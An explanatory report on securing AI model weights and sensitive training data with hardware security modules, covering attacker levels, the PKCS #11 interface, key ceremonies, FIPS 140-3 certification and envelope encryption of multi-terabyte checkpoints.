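# Hardware Security Modules and Key Management for AI Model Weights and Training Data

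## What encryption keys protect in an AI organisation

Encryption turns readable data (plaintext) into a form that nobody can read without a secret number called a key. Key management means generating these keys, storing them, deciding who may use them and eventually destroying them. Many organisations give part of that work to a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that generates, stores and uses keys without revealing them to the computers it serves. Banks have used HSMs for decades to protect card payments. AI developers need to protect a newer kind of asset, the files that hold their trained models, as well as any confidential training data. Stealing an encrypted file does little harm unless the thief also gets the key or breaks into a computer that is allowed to use it, in which case the encryption gives no protection.

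### Weights, checkpoints and training data

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) described weights as massive matrices stored mostly in those centres, though some researchers still kept them on laptops. The most capable models need terabytes of storage. For example, one trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights, often with the state of the training program, so that a crashed run can resume. The widely used Adam family of training algorithms adds two numbers per weight to that state, so a checkpoint that includes it can be several times as large as the finished model. A long run leaves many checkpoints, and a late one is nearly as valuable as the last.

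RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* that a thief would target a model's weights to avoid the cost of training. That cost was reportedly $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief would still need computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a portion of a word), and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a proposal for scrambling the layout of weights in chip memory, argues that a competitor could serve or adapt a stolen model at negligible marginal cost.

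Once someone steals a copy of a weight file, the developer cannot recall it. The theft leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice it, and the copy runs on any suitable machine without contacting the developer. Replacing the encryption key afterwards protects only the copies the developer still holds. Many limits on a model's content and use are built into the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that an adversary who has the weights could remove those limits and redistribute the model at scale.

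The law helps a little once weights have been stolen. In its report on openly available weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) observed that the effect of take-down requests depends on a model's size and use, because large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. Such requests don't work against a private copy on the thief's own servers. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. Its notes refer to a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024.

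Training data vary in sensitivity. RAND left them out of its study partly because developers often scrape them from public sources or buy them from commercial aggregators, and so have less exclusive control over them. The sensitive data are those that others can't simply download, including records of users' conversations, text licensed from publishers or supplied by customers, and hazardous scientific material such as protocols for work with dangerous pathogens. A developer may collect this hazardous material to test a model or to filter what it learns.

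RAND considers the large size of model weights an advantage for the defender. This view has some support, because transferring two terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes nearly four and a half hours, and a fragment of the file is of little use. Size gives training data less protection, since a single page of a patient's records or of a protocol is enough to cause harm and fits into a message.

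### Encryption in brief

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The usual method, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), takes keys of up to 256 bits, and modern processors run it fast enough to encrypt terabytes of data. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, roughly 10^77, so an attacker is better off looking for where the key is stored than trying to guess it. The key is only 32 bytes long, so it can be locked inside a device, but it can also be pasted into an email by mistake.

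Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. In a related operation, the private key creates digital signatures and the public key verifies them. These methods are much too slow for bulk data, so systems use them to agree on or deliver a symmetric key, then encrypt the data with that key. A web browser does this every time it opens a secure connection.

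An attacker who cannot read an encrypted checkpoint may still be able to flip bits in it, and some older encryption methods will decrypt the file into altered weights without reporting an error. Authenticated encryption detects such changes by using the key to compute a short tag over the encrypted data. The decrypting program checks the tag and rejects the file if even one bit has changed. The tag can also cover an unencrypted label, such as the model's name and version, so that a swapped file fails the check. AES-GCM, the most common form, needs a new number (a nonce) for each encryption under the same key, and repeating a nonce weakens both the secrecy and the tag's protection against tampering.

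Encrypting a large file, such as a model checkpoint, usually involves two keys. A data key encrypts the file, and a wrapping key, which stays inside the HSM, encrypts the data key. Programs often reach the HSM through a key management service (KMS), which applies access rules and logs each use.

### One checkpoint from training to backup

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (on a disk or tape), in transit (crossing a network) and in use (in memory while a program works on them). Ordinary encryption suits the first two because nobody needs to compute with data while they are being stored or sent. However, weights encrypted this way must be decrypted before a chip can multiply them. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but they are still far too slow for models of this size.

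A checkpoint therefore starts as plaintext. During training, the weights sit in the memory of the accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, and the training program rewrites them at every step. That program can read them, as can the operating system beneath it, administrators with full rights on the machines, and anyone who manages to run code inside the job. No storage key is involved yet. *CloakLM* notes as a mitigating factor that training tends to run on uniform, purpose-built clusters whose configuration the owners control more tightly.

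The program saves the checkpoint by sending it to a storage service. If the developer has switched on encryption for internal traffic, a temporary session key protects the checkpoint in transit. The storage service commonly encrypts the file itself, so it briefly handles plaintext. It encrypts the file under a data key and keeps that key only in wrapped form. This prevents someone who steals a disk from reading the file, but not someone who steals a researcher's login, because the service decrypts the file for any request that passes the access rules. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring a separate permission to use the key, or by encrypting the file before it leaves the cluster so that the storage service never handles plaintext.

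The next stage is evaluation, in which a test server calls the KMS to unwrap the data key, then decrypts the checkpoint and loads it. During the tests, the weights are in plaintext again, and the test program and the machine's administrators can access them. Researchers also make working copies, and RAND lists additional, less secure copies of sensitive data among the ways to get around a security system.

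Some outside evaluators also need access to the weights that encryption keys protect. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends a shared vocabulary of black-box, grey-box and white-box access. A black-box tester only sends inputs and reads outputs, so needs no key, while a white-box tester examines the weights and internal workings, which requires either an account on the developer's machines or a copy the tester can decrypt. RUSI also recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation, which makes a blanket refusal of access hard to defend.

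Inference (running the finished model for users) probably creates the most plaintext copies of the weights. Every group of servers obtains the data key, decrypts the same checkpoint and holds the weights in accelerator memory for as long as the service runs. Customers receive only answers, but the serving program can read the weights, and so, without further protection, can whoever controls the hardware, who is often not the developer. *CloakLM* describes inference as spread over rented accelerators and shared data centres, using a checkpoint that stays the same across millions of requests. In on-premises deployment, a separate organisation runs the model, so the administrators are not the developer's staff.

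The server uses the data key to decrypt the file when loading it, so an intruder who later reaches the server's memory can read the decrypted copy without the key. Confidential computing is meant to protect this copy by running the program in a hardware-isolated area that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read. RAND introduces it only at the fourth of its five security levels.

Another copy has gone to backup, perhaps in a different region, where it stays encrypted for years. Only the restore process needs to read it, but that process needs the key, so the key must last as long as the backup. If every copy of the key is lost, the backup can't be read. Destroying the key can therefore serve as a way to delete data, since it makes even forgotten encrypted copies unreadable, but it doesn't affect plaintext copies on servers. A thief who takes the encrypted backup today can also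 keep it and decrypt it if the key leaks later.

Encryption at rest protects the checkpoint in storage and backup. During training, evaluation and inference, the developer relies on control over the machines and the people who run them.

### Attackers and security levels

How much control an organisation needs depends on who might attack it. In a 2024 study drawing on interviews with more than 30 experts, RAND sorted attacks into five operational capacities (OC1 to OC5) and defined a matching security level (SL1 to SL5) for each. The table condenses these definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces.

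| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to, at most | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited security expertise, several days, $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted attacks | SL1: can likely thwart OC1 |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable security professional, several weeks, $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2: can likely thwart most of OC2 |
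| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | SL3: can likely thwart OC3 |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions, a year, $10 million, state resources | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most of OC4 |
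| OC5: top-priority operations by the top such institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, $1 billion, state infrastructure | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most of OC5 |

The classes are thresholds along a continuum, and each budget covers a single operation. The budgets exclude a state's earlier spending on reusable tools, so they are a poor guide to how readily a state will attempt an attack. Ability varies widely between attackers. For example, RAND (2024) said when announcing the study that an amateur might have a less than 20 per cent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a model's machine-learning software, while the most capable state might have a more than 80 per cent chance. These figures are experts' judgements about one operation against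 an average technology company with ordinary defences, and repeated attempts raise the odds.

RAND's scale of attackers includes insiders only from OC3 upward. RAND warns that SL2 does not address insiders, even though they are among the biggest risks for a system at that level. This matters for keys because an employee with permission to decrypt does not need to break the encryption. Outsiders can gain the same access through exposed credentials or faulty configurations. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues applied the scale to the technical know-how behind AI models, their experts judged that every class of attacker, including OC1, could exploit these weaknesses.

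RAND offers the levels as guidelines, not requirements. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against everybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 to be out of reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) still defines SL5 as a posture that could plausibly thwart top-priority state operations. Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, but she said that nobody states the levels publicly.

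### Kinds of evidence about keys

Whether keys stay safe from these attackers depends partly on engineering and partly on habit, and no single kind of evidence covers both. Design documents and certificates can show what an HSM is supposed to do and what an independent laboratory has checked. Calculation can show whether one small key can protect terabytes of weights. Researchers use formal analysis to check mathematically whether any permitted sequence of a device's commands reveals a key, and laboratory attacks to test whether real equipment resists a skilled person with time and tools. Scans of code and other published material show how often developers leave keys where anyone can find them. Breach reports describe how attackers obtained keys, or got a service to use keys on their behalf, in the cases that came to light. Standards and statements from experts and developers cover what organisations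 ought to do and what they claim to be doing.

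## How a hardware security module keeps keys inside

An HSM is a small computer in a sealed protective case that other machines can use only through a limited set of commands. A server can use these commands to create a key, encrypt or decrypt a short piece of data, or sign a message, but no ordinary command returns the key itself. Some HSMs are cards that fit inside a server, others are network appliances that many servers share, and the smallest plug into a USB port. An AI developer would normally use one to hold the wrapping key for its checkpoints.

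Outsiders learn about hardware security modules mainly from interface specifications, certification records and security policies. A security policy is a public document in which the manufacturer describes a device's boundary, users and operating rules. Manufacturers supply much of this material themselves, and few publish the software that runs inside their devices. The material is good evidence of how a device is supposed to work, but weaker evidence that it works that way in practice.

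### Inside the case

The physical boundary of an HSM encloses every part that handles an unprotected key. Many manufacturers fill the case with hard resin, so that anyone who cuts or dissolves it is likely to destroy the chips. More expensive designs wrap the electronics in a flexible sheet of fine conducting tracks. A drill or probe that breaks a track changes the sheet's electrical resistance, and a battery-powered circuit detects the change even when the device has no mains power.

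Other sensors measure temperature and supply voltage. A chilled memory chip can hold its contents after losing power, perhaps long enough for an attacker to remove and read it. A brief voltage spike can make a processor skip an instruction, such as the one that checks a password.

When a sensor detects tampering, the device erases its secrets, a process called zeroisation. This has to be quick, so many designs keep one master key in a small battery-backed memory and encrypt all the other stored keys under it. Overwriting the master key makes the rest unreadable. Sensors respond the same way to accidents as to attacks, so a flat battery or a rough move between data centres can also wipe an HSM.

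The device also has to generate keys that nobody can predict. It measures a source of physical noise, such as tiny variations in the timing of a circuit, tests the measurements for obvious faults, and uses them to seed an algorithm that produces the key. If a poor noise source limited the generator to 2^40 starting states, an attacker testing a billion keys per second could try all the resulting keys in about 18 minutes. Each key would still be 256 bits long, and inspecting a single key would not reveal the fault.

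A processor inside the module encrypts data and checks whether a user may make a request. Because both happen inside the module, the key never enters the server's memory, so an intruder with full control of the server's operating system can't read it there.

The processor's own software, its firmware, could override all of these protections, so the device accepts only firmware that carries the manufacturer's digital signature. At start-up, a small program in permanent memory checks the signature on the next program before running it, and that program may check another. These checks keep out an intruder's firmware, but they leave customers dependent on the manufacturer, because anyone who obtained its signing key could write an update that exports customers' keys.

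### One session on the PKCS #11 interface

Most HSMs support PKCS #11, a common set of commands that the standards body OASIS maintains, so the same program can work with devices from different manufacturers. For example, a developer might use these commands to create a wrapping key and later use that key to recover the data key for a checkpoint.

The program first loads a library from the HSM's manufacturer and calls C_GetSlotList, which returns the identifiers of the available slots. A slot is a connection point, and the device behind it (or one customer's partition of a shared device) is a token. The program then opens a session with a token and logs in with a PIN, which for a server is usually a long password. On HSMs from Thales, one of the largest makers, trying to generate a key without a required login returns the error CKR_USER_NOT_LOGGED_IN, according to the company's *Key management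 functions*.

To generate the key, the program calls C_GenerateKey with the session, the type of key and a template, which is a list of attributes for the new key. The template for a wrapping key would ask for a 256-bit AES key that stays on the token after the session ends. It would also set two attributes that govern secrecy:

- CKA_SENSITIVE, set to true, stops any program from reading the key's value in plaintext.
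- CKA_EXTRACTABLE, set to false, also stops programs from exporting the key in encrypted form.

The *Cryptographic Token Interface Standard* (PKCS #11; older version, Cryptsoft's online copy) does not let a token reveal the protected parts of a key that is marked either sensitive or unextractable. It also prevents a program from relaxing these settings later. A developer needs both settings because a key that is sensitive but extractable can still leave the device encrypted under a second key, and an attacker who knows the second key can decrypt it. Some published attacks on HSMs use this route.

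C_GenerateKey returns a handle, a number that refers to the key inside the device. An attacker who copies the handle cannot use the key without a logged-in session.

When the developer needs the checkpoint, the program reads the wrapped data key from storage and sends it to the HSM for decryption, along with the wrapping key's handle. The HSM checks that the user has logged in and that the wrapping key's attributes allow decryption. It then decrypts the data key internally and returns it in plaintext. This result must also be kept secret, because those 32 bytes are enough to decrypt a two-terabyte file. Another PKCS #11 command, C_UnwrapKey, keeps the data key inside the HSM and returns only a handle, but then the HSM would have to decrypt the whole checkpoint itself.

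After this exchange, the application has the PIN, the handle and the plaintext data key in its memory. The manufacturer's library also processes these values, and the operating system and its administrators can read all of them. Only the HSM's firmware has access to the wrapping key. The firmware receives no information about who started the program or what they intend to do with the checkpoint.

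In version 2.20 of the standard, a private key can have an attribute named CKA_ALWAYS_AUTHENTICATE, which requires the user to provide a PIN each time the key is used. This suits a person who signs a software release. But a server that has to restart unattended needs its PIN stored where it can read it, and an intruder on that server can usually read it too.

### Key extraction and key misuse

An HSM is built to prevent key extraction, which means copying a key out of its store. It can't by itself prevent key misuse, in which an attacker gets the store to use the key without ever obtaining a copy. This is because requests from an intruder who has taken over an authorised program look exactly like the program's own.

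Someone who extracts a wrapping key can decrypt every data key under it on their own computer, without leaving a trace, for as long as they hold the encrypted files. The owner has to create a new wrapping key and wrap the data keys again. Someone who misuses a wrapping key inside the HSM can decrypt data keys only until the owner revokes the login, but the data keys they have already extracted this way still work. In the 2011 breach of DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, intruders misused signing keys held in HSMs to issue false certificates.

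An access policy limits misuse by restricting which programs may use a key and for which operations. For example, a policy might let the inference service decrypt data keys only for released models, not for unfinished checkpoints. The HSM can enforce simple restrictions through a key's attributes. A KMS in front of it can apply finer ones based on factors such as the program's identity, the network it calls from or the label on the wrapped key.

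Rate limits are more useful for a large collection of records, each with its own key, than for model weights. Suppose a developer has 500 model checkpoints, each with its own data key. At ten requests per minute, an intruder could unwrap all 500 keys in 50 minutes. At one request per hour, it would take almost three weeks, which gives the developer a fair chance of noticing. But the intruder probably wants the latest model most, and one request is enough to unwrap its key. The limit also has to be high enough for legitimate emergencies, such as restarting hundreds of servers after a power cut.

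Audit logs usually record the time, the user account, the command and whether it succeeded. Some HSMs link each entry to the one before with a cryptographic code, so deleting or altering an entry breaks the chain. Logs help investigators learn which data keys an intruder obtained. They can help prevent a theft only if someone reads them promptly, and an entry made under a stolen login looks normal unless some other detail, such as the hour or the number of requests, is unusual.

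RAND suggests a similar arrangement for model weights. Most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to all of its weights, so a developer could give staff copy-resistant interfaces that run the model without handing over the file. As with a hardware security module, an intruder can still send requests through the interface.

### Roles, quorums and the key ceremony

PKCS #11 defines two kinds of user. A security officer prepares the token and sets the ordinary user's PIN, while the ordinary user creates and uses keys. Many HSMs add further roles, such as an auditor who can read the logs but can't use any keys. Because the roles are separate, an administrator who maintains the device can't automatically decrypt with its keys. The separation is incomplete if the security officer can reset the user's PIN and log in with the new one.

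Organisations can require several people to act together. In an M-of-N quorum, N people hold credentials and any M of them can approve an operation. Some devices count approvals. Others divide a secret into shares, commonly with a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, and store each share on a smart card.

This example of Shamir's method uses a 2-of-3 quorum and arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17. If the secret is 5, the device picks a random slope, say 3, and forms the line y = 5 + 3x. The three custodians receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. One point reveals nothing about the secret, because exactly one line connects it to each possible secret from 0 to 16. For a quorum of M, the device replaces the line with a polynomial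 of degree M − 1.

Choosing M and N means balancing the risk of collusion against the risk of losing the secret. Suppose each card has an independent 5 per cent chance of being lost or broken before anyone needs it. A 5-of-5 quorum would then fail about 23 per cent of the time. A 3-of-5 quorum would fail only if three or more cards were missing, about 0.12 per cent of the time, but three dishonest custodians could act without the others. These figures understate the risk of loss if several custodians keep their cards in the same building or leave the company together.

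A quorum suits rare operations such as changing an access policy, restoring a backup or deleting a wrapping key. Thiergart and colleagues' key measures for SL5 include dual authorisation for critical operations involving the most sensitive models. Requiring two people to approve every routine decryption is much harder, and a developer that automates those decryptions is again relying on the access policy.

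An organisation usually creates its most important keys in a key ceremony, a scripted procedure carried out in front of witnesses. The participants check the HSM's serial number, seals and firmware version. They initialise the device, issue the custodians' cards, generate the wrapping key with the agreed attributes, make a backup and test that it restores. The witnesses then sign a record of every step, and the custodians store their cards in separate places.

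The key ceremony provides evidence about the key's early history that later inspection cannot fully supply. Two read-only PKCS #11 attributes, CKA_ALWAYS_SENSITIVE and CKA_NEVER_EXTRACTABLE, provide some of this evidence by showing whether a key has had its protective settings since the token created it. A key generated on a laptop and then imported may be just as hard to read from the HSM as one generated inside it, but a copy may remain on the laptop.

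### Backup, cloning and loss

HSM manufacturers provide a separate backup mechanism, even for keys that programs cannot extract through PKCS #11, because one hardware fault would otherwise destroy them. The HSM encrypts the key under a backup secret shared only by devices in the same group, and can then write the encrypted key to a file or a backup device. Restoring it may require the quorum's cards.

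Cloning copies keys directly between two HSMs. Each device first checks a certificate from the manufacturer to confirm that the other is a genuine HSM and that both belong to the same group. They then agree on a temporary key and use it to encrypt the transfer. No server handles the wrapping key in plaintext.

"Non-extractable" therefore means only that the key cannot be exported through the programming interface. The people who control the backup can still load the same key into another HSM. A thief with a backup file, a compatible HSM and enough custodians' cards could do this too, so the owner has to guard all the backups and cards as carefully as the original device.

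If an organisation loses every copy of a wrapping key, it can no longer read any file that depends on that key, and the manufacturer can't help. A developer might recover a finished model from the memory of inference servers that were still running, but would lose older checkpoints and datasets that existed only in encrypted form. Running several HSMs in different cities protects against fire and hardware faults, but not against a mistaken deletion that the devices copy to one another within seconds. An organisation therefore also needs an offline backup and custodians who still have their cards.

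### What a FIPS 140-3 certificate covers

Buyers can't open an HSM to check these protections, so they rely on certificates. The main standard is Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-3, which the US Secretary of Commerce approved in March 2019. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that it takes its requirements from an international standard, ISO/IEC 19790:2012. The product that receives a certificate is a cryptographic module, which can be a device, a chip or a piece of software. FIPS 140-3 has four levels:

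| Level | Physical protection | Login |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts; software needs no physical protection | None required |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show signs of tampering | By role, such as operator or administrator |
| 3 | A strong enclosure; if it has covers or doors, opening them erases unprotected keys | By individual identity |
| 4 | Detection of penetration from any direction, with immediate erasure; protection against abnormal voltage and temperature and against deliberately induced faults | By individual identity, with more than one factor |

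The levels also cover the module's interfaces. According to atsec (2019), an accredited testing laboratory, the higher levels require a trusted channel for sensitive values. A module gets a rating in each area of the requirements, and its overall level is the lowest of these ratings. For example, Apple submitted a key store for level 2 overall with level 3 physical security.

Level 3 is the usual target for an HSM. Crypto4A (2026), a Canadian manufacturer that reached it in August, says the level requires strong protection against physical tampering, identity-based authentication and secure key management. ExecutiveBiz's *Thales TCT Luna T-Series HSMs Secure FIPS 140-3 Validation* reports that a line of HSMs for the US government reached the same level. Yubico announced Level 3 for the YubiHSM 2 FIPS, a small USB device. These products differ greatly in speed and capacity, which the level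 does not measure.

The level also does not correspond to RAND's scale of attackers. Thiergart and colleagues require at least level 3 for the devices that encrypt traffic between SL5 sites, but also require two such devices in series, from different suppliers. They evidently don't expect one certified device to stop a top-priority state operation.

NIST certifies modules jointly with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. They have certified over 5,000 since the programme began, according to NIST's web page *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (2016, still updated). The manufacturer hires an independent, accredited laboratory to examine the design documents and source code. The laboratory checks that each algorithm produces the right answers for known inputs, that the module tests itself at start-up and stops if a test fails, and that users can't reach functions outside their role.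 For hardware above level 1, it also tries to open the case or probe inside without leaving marks or triggering a response. The two agencies review the laboratory's report before issuing a certificate.

NIST's record for the Go Cryptographic Module, a software library, lists its overall level as 1 and its physical security as "N/A". The certificate applies only when the module runs in its approved mode, and it gives no assurance about the strength of keys loaded from outside. A supplier can truthfully call both this library and a tamper-resistant HSM "FIPS 140-3 validated", so a buyer needs to check the level and conditions on the certificate.

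The certificate doesn't cover the calling application. It also excludes access rules, key policies, custodians and the key ceremony, as 808bits points out in *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026). A laboratory can confirm that an HSM rejects a wrong PIN, but it doesn't check whether the customer keeps the right PIN in a shared document. Customers can also switch off the approved mode, and the same article repeats an unnamed sales engineer's claim that over 90 per cent of buyers of such HSMs do so. The figure is hearsay from one person, but buyers can easily check how their own devices are set up.

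A certificate also doesn't cover newer firmware, because it applies to specific versions. The *FIPS 140 IUT snapshot* from sec-certs, a project that archives certification records, lists firmware 2.2.0 and 2.3.0 of the HSM behind Amazon's key management service separately among modules under test. When a new version fixes a security flaw, a customer may have to choose between installing it without a certificate and running the flawed version until the new one is certified.

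In *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Ryan Hurst reported that 324 of 415 validated modules (78 per cent) had no recorded public update after their first validation. The figure probably exaggerates neglect, because the programme only began accepting FIPS 140-3 submissions in September 2020 and many of the modules may have been recent. In a comment below the article, Peter Hesse blamed the rules, arguing that a manufacturer who changes the code faces high costs and a wait of a year or more, so leaving a bug alone is cheaper.

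The certified boundary can also exclude software that the device needs to start safely. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* gives the example of U-Boot, an open-source program that starts many embedded devices and helps check the firmware's signature in some certified modules. Researchers at the security company Binarly found flaws in how U-Boot processes firmware images, outside the cryptography. The public record may list only a manufacturer's own variant of U-Boot, so a customer can't tell whether it contains the fixes. Hurst disclosed that he advises Binarly, but his suggestion that customers ask manufacturers for evidence about their particular version is still sensible.

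### Retired certificates and the validation queue

The transition period for the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, ended on 21 September 2026. NIST had scheduled the remaining certificates to move to a historical list that day, though one table on its website gives 22 September. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026), published on 21 September, also dates the move to that day. NIST supports continued use of modules on the historical list in existing systems, but US federal agencies should not include them in new purchases.

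The retirement of FIPS 140-2 did not make HSMs certified under it easier to break, and NIST says that FIPS 140-3, the new standard, made few major changes to the technical requirements. Private AI developers are generally free to keep using these HSMs unless a contract or regulator requires a current certificate. The retirement matters more to developers who sell to the US government and to anyone choosing an HSM they expect to keep for many years.

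Manufacturers seeking new certificates still face a queue, although it has become shorter. Sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2026) for 25 July had 245 entries, and its snapshot for 6 September had 201. NIST's *Modules In Process List* (2026) had 181 on 30 November, about a quarter fewer than in July. These counts don't indicate whether reviewers worked faster or laboratories submitted fewer modules, and they exclude products still in laboratory testing.

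The November list includes several widely used HSMs, among them the Thales Luna K7, Entrust's nShield 5s, two versions of IBM's 4770 and three entries for Amazon's KMS HSM. A product on the list may already have a certificate for earlier firmware. Waiting times vary, and NIST notes that the laboratory or the manufacturer may be the one who has to act next. One Intel module spent at least 341 days on the list, 250 of them waiting for a review to begin, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

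The delay affects how soon buyers can get newer algorithms in certified products. A large quantum computer could break the public-key methods that many HSMs use to exchange keys, though AES with 256-bit keys should remain secure. Encrypted backups that must stay secret for decades could therefore be at risk if a public-key method protects their data keys. Hurst (2026), in *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?*, found that 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records covered at least one of the two main replacement algorithms, ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Only six of the 23 were HSMs. The widely used OpenSSL software library released both algorithms in April 2025 and received its certificate about 19 months later.

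### Comparing places to keep a key

A dedicated HSM is one of several places to keep a key. A cloud HSM is a device, or a partition of one, that a cloud provider houses and a customer controls. A cloud KMS is a key management service that the provider runs for its customers. A TPM is a security chip in one computer. A software vault is a program that runs on an ordinary server and stores encrypted keys and passwords. The table describes typical arrangements, and individual products differ.

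| Key store | Who can use the key | Who can copy the key | What is certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated HSM | Programs and staff with a login to the device | Nobody in plaintext; custodians can clone it to another HSM | The device, usually at level 3 |
| Cloud HSM | The customer's programs and staff with a login; the provider maintains the hardware but has no login to the keys | Nobody in plaintext; encrypted backups can restore it to a compatible HSM | The HSM, but not the customer's settings |
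| Cloud KMS | Any account or program that the access policy allows, including the provider's own services if the customer permits | Normally nobody in plaintext; the provider's HSMs copy it among themselves | The HSMs behind the service, but not the customer's access policy |
| TPM | Software on that computer, sometimes only if the machine started with approved software | Nobody, if its creator fixed the key to the chip | The chip, in some models |
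| Software vault | Programs with a valid login to the vault | The vault program, and anyone who can read the server's memory | At most the encryption library, often at level 1 |

A software vault offers the least protection against extraction, because the key has to be in ordinary memory while the vault uses it. It may still have better access rules and logs than a poorly managed HSM. A cloud KMS is probably the easiest to connect to thousands of servers, and its central policy makes it simpler to withdraw access, but the customer has to trust the provider to enforce that policy correctly. A dedicated HSM removes this dependence, but the customer takes on the key ceremonies, backups and repairs.

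Developers can combine these stores. For example, a TPM can hold the credential a server uses to identify itself to a KMS, while an HSM behind the KMS holds the wrapping key. An intruder on that server can't copy the credential or the wrapping key, but can still use the TPM to prove the server's identity and then have the KMS decrypt a checkpoint's data key.

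## Encrypting terabytes of weights with a hardware-held key

In envelope encryption, servers encrypt and decrypt the weights with 32-byte data keys, and the HSM needs to process only those keys. A small device can therefore protect files of any size. Most of the evidence about this method comes from arithmetic and the published limits of the algorithms.

### Why the weights stay outside the HSM

Key services accept only small requests. Amazon's KMS encrypts at most 4,096 bytes per call. Google's equivalent allows 64 KiB, or 8 KiB if an HSM holds the key. Amazon also limits how often a customer can call. The default quota varies by region but is on the order of 10,000 symmetric operations per second. Encrypting a two-terabyte checkpoint with Amazon's KMS would take about 488 million calls, or 13.5 hours at that rate. If 1,000 servers sharing that quota each loaded a full copy this way, they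 would need more than 18 months.

Sending the weights through the HSM would also do little to keep them secret, because the server needs them in plaintext to compute with them. The one advantage would be that the data key never leaves the HSM, so an intruder on the server would have to copy terabytes of weights instead of a 32-byte key. Envelope encryption gives up this advantage for speed.

To save a checkpoint with envelope encryption:

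1. The training program asks the KMS for a new data key under a particular wrapping key.
2. The HSM generates 32 random bytes, encrypts them under the wrapping key, and returns both the plaintext and the wrapped version.
3. The program encrypts the checkpoint with the plaintext data key.
4. The program stores the wrapped data key beside the encrypted checkpoint and erases the plaintext data key from memory.

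To load the checkpoint, a server has the KMS unwrap the data key and then decrypts the file itself. A data key wrapped with AES-GCM is about 60 bytes (32 for the key, 12 for the nonce and 16 for the tag), plus any labels the service adds. It can stay in ordinary storage because it is useless without the wrapping key.

### Splitting a two-terabyte checkpoint

AES-GCM can't encrypt two terabytes in one call. It numbers 16-byte blocks with a 32-bit counter, which limits each call to 2^32 − 2 blocks of data, or 32 bytes less than 64 GiB. Past that limit, the counter would wrap around and the keystream would repeat. A two-terabyte file therefore has to be encrypted in at least 30 pieces.

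Much smaller chunks are more practical. A program shouldn't use decrypted data until it has checked the tag for the whole chunk, so with 64 GiB chunks it would have to hold 64 GiB of unchecked weights. Smaller chunks also let several processors work at once, and they let a server fetch a damaged chunk again without repeating the rest. The following example uses 64 MiB chunks and 1,000 servers that each read the whole file.

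| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint size | 1 trillion parameters × 2 bytes | 2 TB |
| Number of chunks | 2 trillion bytes ÷ 67,108,864 bytes, rounded up | 29,803 |
| Storage for tags | 29,803 × 16 bytes | About 477 KB |
| HSM calls with one data key per checkpoint | 1,000 servers × 1 key | 1,000 |
| HSM calls with one wrapped key per chunk | 1,000 servers × 29,803 keys | About 29.8 million |

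At 10,000 calls per second, the KMS would need a tenth of a second to handle the requests if each checkpoint had a single data key, and almost 50 minutes if each chunk had its own wrapped key. Using chunk keys would also create 29.8 million log entries, making any suspicious request hard to find. Servers that load only part of a model would need fewer chunk keys, but the difference would still be large.

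If a developer wants a different key for each chunk, the server can derive them all from the data key with a one-way function. This needs no extra HSM calls, but anyone who steals the data key can derive the chunk keys too.

One data key is strong enough for a two-terabyte file, which contains 125 billion AES blocks. Under one key, AES never turns two different inputs into the same output, whereas truly random blocks would occasionally repeat, so an observer could in principle use the lack of repeats to tell encrypted data from random data. With 125 billion blocks, the chance of this working is about 2 in 10^17, and success wouldn't reveal the weights.

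### Choosing nonces

Each AES-GCM encryption takes a 12-byte nonce, which can be public but must never repeat under the same key. AES-GCM uses the key and nonce to generate a stream of bits, then XORs this stream with the plaintext. If two chunks share a key and a nonce, they also share the stream, so an attacker can cancel it out and learn how the two plaintexts differ. If one of the chunks is public, for example an unchanged part of an open model that the developer has fine-tuned, the attacker can recover the other. A repeated nonce can also reveal the secret value used to compute the authentication tags, which lets the attacker forge them.

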